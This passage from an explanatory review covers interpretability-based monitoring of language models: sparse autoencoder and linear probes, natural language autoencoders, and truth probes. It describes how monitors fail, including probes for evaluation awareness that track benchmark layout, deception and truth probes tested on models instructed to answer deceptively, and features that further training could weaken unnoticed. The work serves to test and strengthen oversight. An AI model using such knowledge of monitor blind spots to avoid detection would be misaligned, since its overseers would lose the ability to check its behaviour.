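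The difference in pooling seems to account for much of the disagreement. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues used maximum pooling for the SAE probes as well, and the SAE win rate against last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes, which can also read the whole text, to the competing methods. Tillman and Mossing didn't test attention probes. In the Google DeepMind study, maximum pooling helped only slightly, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that marks the end of the user's turn.

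Work from 2026 on better dictionaries has not improved detection. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the training loss and, in a test on one small model, found no gain on the same 113 tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduced a type of dictionary whose features are more consistent across training runs, but it performed only about as well as the best SAEs in detection.

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that their disappointing results all come from tasks where the concept is known beforehand, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' dataset, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences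 before running the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The SAE feature they noticed responded mostly to full stops, and they found that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop while the human ones often ended with a space. They then reached the same conclusion without the SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. The SAE's advantage here is mostly convenience, because its features are already separate and many have descriptions, while a probe combines everything it has learned in a single direction.

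When the concept is known and there are labelled examples, a plain probe or an attention probe is a better starting point than an SAE. An SAE is worth trying when there are no labels, or when developers suspect that their labels track something other than the concept.

### Turning an activation into a sentence

A feature from a dictionary still needs a name, and the dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, avoid both problems by describing an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and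 tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the description can't be graded directly. Researchers can instead measure how close the reconstruction is to the original activation.

Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught both copies with summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of what a language model might be thinking at each point in a text. After this stage the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement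 learning raised that to between 60 and 80%.

The method can suggest explanations that researchers would not otherwise have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

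But the descriptions contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text the open model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. This measure is strict, since it counts a claim as unsupported even if it correctly describes something the open model had inferred but the text didn't state. Invented names, however, are plain errors. In a rerun of the training method, a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell led to a description with three different names, all wrong.

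The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records and named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The detail was false, but it pointed to the right subject, so it could still help the reconstructor.

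Good reconstruction by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is weak evidence that its descriptions are accurate, because the loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced the summaries in the first stage of training with implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

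The two main studies had different results on whether more training makes the problem of made-up claims worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that an index combining unsupported claims and writing faults rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

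They also found that the loss fails to reward some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single prediction is still zero and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from a copy of the activation, using the description as a guide. Ruling out two directions helps with this task, so the verbalizer is rewarded for it. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It did not eliminate those claims, since the reward still comes from predicting activations.

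Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They also note that a verbalizer's descriptions could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains, which is much less of a concern with a probe because it makes only a single linear calculation. NLAs require too much computation to monitor all traffic. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so even one transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, whereas a linear probe can score every token as the model runs.

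## When a feature captures only part of a concept

Developers name a feature after the concept in their labels, or after the texts on which it is strongest. The name is a guess about how the feature will behave on other texts. A feature captures a concept only partly when it misses some examples of the concept or also responds to other things. Such a feature can look perfect in testing, because test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and have the same gaps.

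### Features that are too narrow or too broad

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search the dictionaries of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B for features that matched given concepts. The agents wrote short texts to test each candidate, and some candidates responded to only some examples of the concept. One candidate for "text in Portuguese" had a strength of 33.8 on a Portuguese passage about a Sunday morning but 0 on a Portuguese request to book a restaurant table. A monitor built on this feature would miss the restaurant request however low its threshold was.

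Another candidate was too broad, since it responded to mentions of the Portuguese language as well as to text written in it. It was active on both Portuguese texts and inactive on a Spanish translation, but its strength was 33.7 on an English text about Portuguese, higher than on either Portuguese text. A safety monitor with the same fault would treat a news report about a bombing as a request for help with one. The researchers had chosen this feature as the benchmark's reference answer. It had an AUROC of 1 on their 20 test texts, and the fault appeared only on a new text from one of the agents.

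Narrow features seem to cause much of the trouble SAE probes have with unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which these probes did badly when the data changed, and removed the features whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This recovered only a little of the lost performance. The features that did seem relevant failed to respond to the new data.

### Features that track something else

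A feature can also track a property that happened to correlate with the concept in the training data. In the two-dimensional example above, the difference of means for truth was w = (3, 0), with a threshold of 4.5. Suppose the three true statements were also familiar and the three false ones unfamiliar. The first number in the activation might then measure familiarity, and we could not tell from the training data. A true but unfamiliar statement at (0.5, 3) scores 1.5, so the probe classifies it as false. A popular misconception at (3, 1) scores 9, so the probe classifies it as true.

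More statements of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because familiarity and truth would be correlated in those as well. Developers need unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods. If some other part of the activation tracks truth, training on these cases will push the probe towards it.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this mistake in probes for whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and chat messages, and benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answers. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, matching the two groups for length, and then had another language model rewrite ordinary messages in the benchmark layout. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test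 prompts. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing them to the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both tests and ordinary requests appeared in both layouts. Its error rate on the rewritten messages was 7.2%, and it correctly identified all of the conversational test prompts. This large improvement shows how much careful pairing can help, but it is weaker evidence that the second probe detects testing itself. The conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues that was also used to train the probe, so it could have learned to identify that collection.

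*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar failure with probes for types of reasoning. It recommends that researchers who combine datasets also measure how well a probe can tell which dataset a text came from. If the probe does this as accurately as it detects the concept, it may be detecting the dataset. Researchers can also subtract the part of the activations that the format predicts and train a new probe on the remainder, though this can remove too much. When every example of a concept comes from one dataset, no calculation can separate the concept from its source.

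### The wrong party and the wrong context

A feature for a state of mind may not distinguish between the parties in a conversation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes features for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To build them, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting features tracked whichever emotion mattered at that point in the text and did not persistently track the emotions of any one character, including the assistant that the model plays.

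In one test prompt, a user had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The desperation feature activated on the token just before the assistant's reply. An operator using this feature to check whether the model was about to do something desperate would be alerted to the user's distress instead. Fiction causes the same confusion, since a lie in a story is a character's and not the model's. Role-play also complicates truth probes, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

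Other features detect a concept well in one setting and fail in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for a feature of answerability, meaning whether the model could answer a given question. The training data came mainly from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. On new questions of the same kind, linear probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single SAE features about 80%.

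They then tested questions that were unanswerable for other reasons. One set had equations with an undefined variable, and another had questions about the age of somebody who isn't famous. The linear probe did well on the equations but badly on the age questions. Some SAE features transferred to the age questions but did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several SAE features improved results on SQuAD, but elsewhere it did no better than the best single feature. An earlier layer had good features for the other question types, but a search on SQuAD had not picked them out. The model may represent what people call "answerable" as several separate concepts. Deception seems to be similar. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes matched to a particular kind of deception can do better than a universal one.

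### Decodable, used and acted on

A probe's success is often taken to mean more than it does, because people run three claims together:

- The concept can be decoded, so a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The model uses the feature, so its later computation would come out differently without it.
- The model acts on the feature, so its behaviour changes in the way the concept's name suggests.

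Held-out data is the basic test of decoding. Control tasks add a check on whether the probe has simply memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. Random labels have no linguistic pattern, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

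selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On an older language model called ELMo, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network had 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have learned nearly any labelling of the words, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

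Control tasks catch memorising, but they don't catch a probe that has learned the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the model represents the property, which is too generous for concept monitors. If Devbunova had shuffled the labels of the benchmark questions and chat messages, no probe could have predicted them on held-out prompts better than a coin toss. The faulty probe was nearly 99% accurate on its own kind of data, so its selectivity would have been about 49 points.

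Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature. Researchers remove the feature from the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. For a direction w, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the component along w = (3, 0) changes both (2, 1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1). Every statement now has the same probe score, so the model's answers should get worse if they depended on this direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used this approach to measure how much a model relied on information that a probe could decode.

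Sometimes a model doesn't rely on information that a probe can decode from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of brackets. A probe could decode how deeply nested each bracket was, even on new kinds of sequence, but removing that information had almost no effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four larger models and found that a concept's parent category could be decoded in all of them, but the directions representing it had much less influence on the output in Qwen3 14B than in the two Llama models.

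*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The model was told to answer deceptively when asked whether a statement was true, and the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction affects some of the answers, but most stayed the same.

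The researchers then broke the direction down into SAE features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers. Removing another 16, to which both the probe and the model's output were sensitive, changed 12.1%, and removing a random 16 changed 0.7%. The features that weigh most in a probe therefore need not be the ones that affect the model's answers most. Removing the truth features didn't make the model more honest. In the run where the researchers counted the changes, nearly all were from "True" to "False", whatever the facts, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

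An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The model may not use the feature, or it may have a second copy of the information that the ablation didn't remove.

Steering tests whether the model acts on a feature, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αw.

When α is 1, a false statement at (0, 1) moves to (3, 1), the average position of the true statements. If the model then treats the statement as true, it uses the feature. Researchers compare the result with the effect of a shift of the same length in a random direction, since any large shift can disturb the output. They also try several values of α, because some features have opposite effects at different strengths.

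Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate the activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" feature tended to rate high. Adding that feature while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" feature lowered it by 303. But a feature that detects a concept often fails to steer the model. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the best agent scored 93 out of 100 for finding features that singled out the right texts, and no agent scored above 32 for finding features that steered the model.

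### Recognising a question and declining it

In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe detected unanswerable questions far more reliably than the model declined them. Of the 3,369 questions, 1,031 had no knowable answer, for example because they asked about the future or a matter of opinion. The probe read the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began its reply. Halfway through the model's layers, it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

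The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered. Along the difference-of-means direction for answerability, the unanswerable questions that it answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined, so its errors were not mainly on borderline cases.

The experiment's answerable questions came from existing quiz and research datasets, while other people wrote the unanswerable ones, so the probe may partly detect the style of a question. A small language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and a person checked only 15 of its verdicts. The experiment didn't include steering, so it can't show whether a stronger signal would have made the model decline more often. Still, it shows that information that almost perfectly separates the two groups can be present just before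 a reply without controlling that reply.

### What a monitor needs

Decoding alone is often enough to raise an alarm, which doesn't require finding a cause. Prasad and colleagues observe that earlier work has generally used correlation for monitoring and causal effects for steering. The answerability probe could even be useful because the model doesn't use what the probe detects. If the result held for other questions, an operator could use the probe to stop the model from answering questions that have no answer.

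The same probe would be nearly useless for predicting the model's behaviour, meaning whether it will decline. A separate probe for whether the model correctly declined reached only 74.1% balanced accuracy at its best layer. This difference matters for any monitor with a name like "deception" or "harmful intent", because its operator will probably take an alarm as a forecast of what the model will do. Such a monitor needs testing against models' later behaviour as well as against labelled texts.

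Decoding is also an unreliable basis for a monitor when someone has a reason to defeat it. If the model doesn't use a feature, further training can weaken or move the feature without making the model worse at its task. A feature that the model depends on is harder to remove. An operator who wants to correct the model's behaviour by editing its activations needs evidence from steering.

A feature can affect a model's output even when a monitor can't reliably read the concept from it, so causal evidence can't replace a test of decoding. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined both properties in models that count objects in pictures. Probes could read the count from some activations in the last layer, but those activations no longer affected the answer. Swapping some activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from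 them. A monitor that relied on those middle-layer activations would therefore raise unreliable alarms.

### An audit of reading and writing

SAE features need separate tests for monitoring and steering, because monitoring uses the activation strengths that the encoder computes, while steering adds a direction from the decoder. The audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) shows that a feature's decoder direction can be almost exactly right even though the encoder never activates the feature.

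Most of the audit concerns a tiny artificial model that does not process language. The model compresses a list of 32 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into 8 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original list. After training, it represented only 22 of the 32 inputs. The true direction for every input is known exactly, unlike in a language model. Bal trained two SAEs on the 8-number activations, a good one and a deliberately poor one, each with 128 features. Bal matched each input to the SAE feature with the closest direction and counted the match as a success if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The audit ignored its sign, so exactly opposite directions also counted as a perfect match.

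In the good SAE, all 22 inputs had a matching feature, but two of those features were never active when their input was present. In the poor SAE, 18 inputs had a match, and three of the matched features failed in the same way. All five failures had the same cause. To save space, the artificial model had put some pairs of inputs on a single line, in opposite directions. For example, input A might move the activation to +1 on the line and input B to −1. The SAE learns one feature for the line, and its encoder replaces negative strengths with zero, so the feature is active for A and inactive for B, even though its direction matches both.

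A monitor for B that used this feature would never raise an alarm, and removing the feature when B was present would change nothing. But when Bal steered along the feature's direction with a negative sign, B's output rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs, depending on the pair. The activation contained the information that the SAE feature discarded, so an ordinary linear probe could detect B by giving the direction a negative weight.

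In the summary, Bal reports that up to 77% of features in a poor SAE are inactive. This figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were never active. Only about a tenth of the matches in that run met the 0.90 standard, so 77% is not the failure rate among features that meet it.

Bal also tried the audit on a real language model, GPT-2-small, using a published SAE at one layer. The test covered 83 concepts, each with eight texts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Since nobody knows the true directions in GPT-2, Bal used the difference of means instead and lowered the standard for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features was never active. One case in seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy,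 cryptography and law, which suggests that many of the matches meant little.

The audit shows that a well-matched feature can be useless for monitoring, and explains one way this happens. It doesn't show how often this happens in large language models, and Bal warns against assuming that the rates from the artificial model apply to them. Before building a monitor on an SAE feature, developers can easily check for the problem by running the SAE on a few hundred texts that contain the concept and counting how often the feature is active.

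### Checking again after retraining

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, and further training can change those activations. Suppose an update lowers the first number of every activation in the truth example by 1. The true statements' scores fall from 6, 9 and 12 to 3, 6 and 9. With the threshold still at 4.5, the probe misses one of the three. Every true statement still outscores every false one, so the AUROC is still 1 and a lower threshold fixes the problem. If the update instead moved the signal for truth from the first number to the second, no threshold would help, and the developers would have to retrain the probe.

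Probes often still work after a model is trained further. Prasad and colleagues trained probes on a base model and found that they also worked on a further-trained version, which they attribute to the shared starting point. A change in the input can also leave a probe's direction intact while shifting its scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a truth probe on plain text, tested it on text in chat format, and found that only the offset differed. A shift in scores from either cause would make an old threshold wrong.

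Retraining an SAE is riskier because it produces a new dictionary. *Position* lists pairs of features that were matched across two SAEs but have descriptions with little in common. In one pair, the first feature responds to mathematical markup and the second to the start of Go and Rust code blocks. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with the same settings, changing only the order of the computer's arithmetic, the share of inputs with a successful match rose from about a tenth to 18 of 22. Bal advises operators to repeat the causal tests after every retraining and to use each SAE only with the exact model version they tested it with.

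Even if the model hasn't changed, a new probe can differ from the old one in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regressions for truth with different penalties on large weights, and all of them had at least 98% accuracy on the training data. Yet of all the features in the top-30 lists for the probes with no penalty and the strongest penalty, only 7% were in both lists. Two such probes could easily fail on different statements. A useful retest therefore includes both the standard test set and the awkward cases: texts that only mention the concept, unfamiliar truths, statements by fictional characters, and examples from settings that the training data left out.

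## Whether a statement is true

Truth probes separate true statements from false ones well when the statements are short and can be judged by recalling a single fact. They do worse when the model has to count or calculate, and telling the model to play a character can shift their scores. Researchers have disagreed for years about what these probes detect, because truth correlates with several other properties in almost any collection of statements.

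### What a truth probe predicts

A truth probe reads the activation h, usually at the last token of a statement s, and its output estimates

Pr(s has the label "true" | h)

for statements like those in the training data. The labels, which people have assigned, are the only definition of truth that goes into the probe.

Popular belief is probably the hardest thing to separate from truth. Many people believe, wrongly, that humans use only 10% of their brains. But probes are typically trained on statements such as which country a city is in or what atomic number an element has. Belief and truth rarely differ on such matters, so a probe could learn either. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, accept that their probes probably capture the overlap between the two. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" found in earlier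 work as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If so, a probe will tend to be wrong wherever most of the model's training text is wrong, and its score will mean little for a question that nobody has answered.

A statement's truth also differs from how likely it is to appear in text. "37 × 91 = 3,367" is true, but hardly anyone has written it down, while a false slogan may appear on thousands of web pages. Truth differs, too, from what the model would answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a truth probe still separated true statements from false ones after a prompt told the model to answer deceptively.

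Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe on a model's activations can correctly classify every statement as true or false. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. An example is the sentence "The probe classifies this sentence as false." It is true if the probe classifies it as false and false if the probe classifies it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. This rules out a perfect probe, but it matters little for a monitor that only has to work on most ordinary statements. Such a monitor fails much more often for other reasons.

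### The first probes, and a problem with searching without labels

Burns and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 with an unsupervised method that looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell instead collected 6,084 statements labeled true or false, on six topics including animals, companies and inventions. They trained small neural networks on the activations these statements produced in OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook. The networks were still fairly accurate when tested on topics left out of their training data. Marks and Tegmark then reported that a linear direction was enough to separate true statements from false ones, that it worked across topics and sentence structures, and that changing activations along it affected a model's output.

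*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the unsupervised method's loss doesn't favour truth over any other property. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property g that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. It outputs g for the version of the question with the answer "yes" and 1 − g for the version with "no". The two outputs add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of the outputs is always 0, so the second term is zero too.

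The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at sorting the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

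Real data is unlikely to contain the stray word "banana", but it often contains people's opinions. When the prompt included the view of a character called Alice, the unsupervised methods predicted her view instead of the review's. The probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. A further experiment avoided this problem by leaving out Alice's opinion on the final text. In its examples, Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method still predicted her wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

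A character's beliefs are as logically consistent as the truth, or nearly so, so adding more rules of logic to the loss is unlikely to help. Labels do help, and an ordinary logistic regression trained on them worked well in all of these experiments, but someone who knows the right answers has to provide them.

### Negated statements

Labelled probes have their own problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's networks on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

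| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 60 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 of 60 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be roughly 18%. The probes in the middle column scored above that but below chance. For the last column, the training data included the original version of every test statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. That may be right, but the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training set, so they would have had little effect on which direction the probes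 learned.

*Truth is universal*, a 2024 reply to this result, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It explains the failure using two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements whatever the wording. The other also separates them, but its sign reverses when the statement contains "not".

A toy example shows how a probe depends on which direction is stronger. The first number in an activation is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second has the same signs for ordinary statements but reversed signs for negated ones. The second number is larger in magnitude in an early layer, and the first is larger in a later layer. At each layer, the probe is the difference of means between the two ordinary statements, one true and one false.

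| Statement | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | (2, 1) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | (−2, −1) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | (2, −1) | 6 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | (−2, 1) | −6 |

The early probe has weights (2, 4) and the later one (4, 2). Both classify the ordinary statements perfectly, so those two rows don't show that the early probe gets every negated statement backwards. If the training data had contained all four statements in equal numbers, the second number would have averaged out and the early probe would have worked too.

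Real models show this pattern. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger and the probes handled negation well.

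Levinstein and Herrmann read the last few layers of their model, so early layers can't explain their result. Bao and colleagues attribute the result to the model. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The choice of probe mattered little except in the weakest models.

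They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. They also read Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of the failures they attribute to weaker models might have disappeared if they had read a few layers later. Under either explanation, a developer should put plenty of negated statements in the training data and test the probe on different negated statements.

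### Transfer to questions, passages and calculations

Bao and colleagues also tested, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, whether probes trained on simple statements would transfer to text that differs by more than a negation. The probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also transferred to question-answer pairs from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, which has quiz questions. On MMLU, they tended to beat probes trained on MMLU itself.

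The probes did about equally well on an MMLU question whether it followed five correctly answered examples or two correct and three incorrect ones. So they seem to evaluate the last answer rather than the general reliability of the text. They also worked when a passage in the prompt determined the right answer, and they could tell accurate summaries of an article from inaccurate ones. Probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights, so the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves.

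Bao and colleagues had the model write 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The accepted answers were meaningfully more accurate than the full set, but an alarm based on the probe would miss nearly two-thirds of errors, so it would need another check to back it up.

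The quiz questions mostly test memory. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that take several steps to check, using facts the model certainly knew. Some listed cities and were true if exactly a stated number of them were in a given country. With two cities, the model can check both facts without counting, and the probes were nearly perfect. With three, performance dropped, and longer lists made it only slightly worse.

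A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on the same task, so the activations contained information about the right answer, but mostly in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes did well on sums with one operation, though at later layers than they did for facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

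The study did not record whether the model could answer these questions. A probe can't detect a result that the model hasn't computed, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have finished counting by the last token of the statement. Longer lists also make the statements longer, which could by itself make the probe less accurate. Models that write out their reasoning would do the counting in text, and a probe at the end of that reasoning might be much more accurate. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might manage more steps even without written reasoning.

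Instructions in the prompt also affect how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that asked "Is the following correct?", gave the statement and ended with "Answer:". At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements about cities when the statements stood alone. With the instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.96. But probes trained on bare statements often did poorly on the same statements inside such a prompt.

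The cue to answer seems to cause much of the difference. When the researchers kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the directions were close to those for bare statements. At "Answer:" the model is about to judge the statement, so a probe there may partly predict the model's own answer. That answer would often be right, and predicting it could be just what an operator wants, but such a probe is less useful for catching the model's wrong answers.

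### General and specific directions

Some researchers have taken failures of transfer to mean that a model has several separate notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific directions exist side by side. They wrote or collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
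- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a chain of implications
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as a person's report of having told a jury the correct information, where "true" means that the behaviour is generally regarded as right.

The spectrum in the paper's title runs from directions that work for every type to directions that work for only one, with most in between. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. A probe trained on facts about the world could therefore rank true statements about Frodo, a fictional character, above false ones. This fits better with the probe tracking agreement with what the model has read than with it tracking the state of the world.

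The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two datasets. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked only literal truth should have got the second dataset's labels backwards and scored near 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The result suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

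A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a general direction existed that training on one type of statement had failed to find. To show that directions specific to one type of statement also exist, the researchers removed several general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe was accurate on the type of statement it was trained on and close to chance on the others.

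Ying and colleagues also explain why probes for different types of truth can look unrelated when they aren't. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, which treats all the numbers in an activation alike. Their alternative is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

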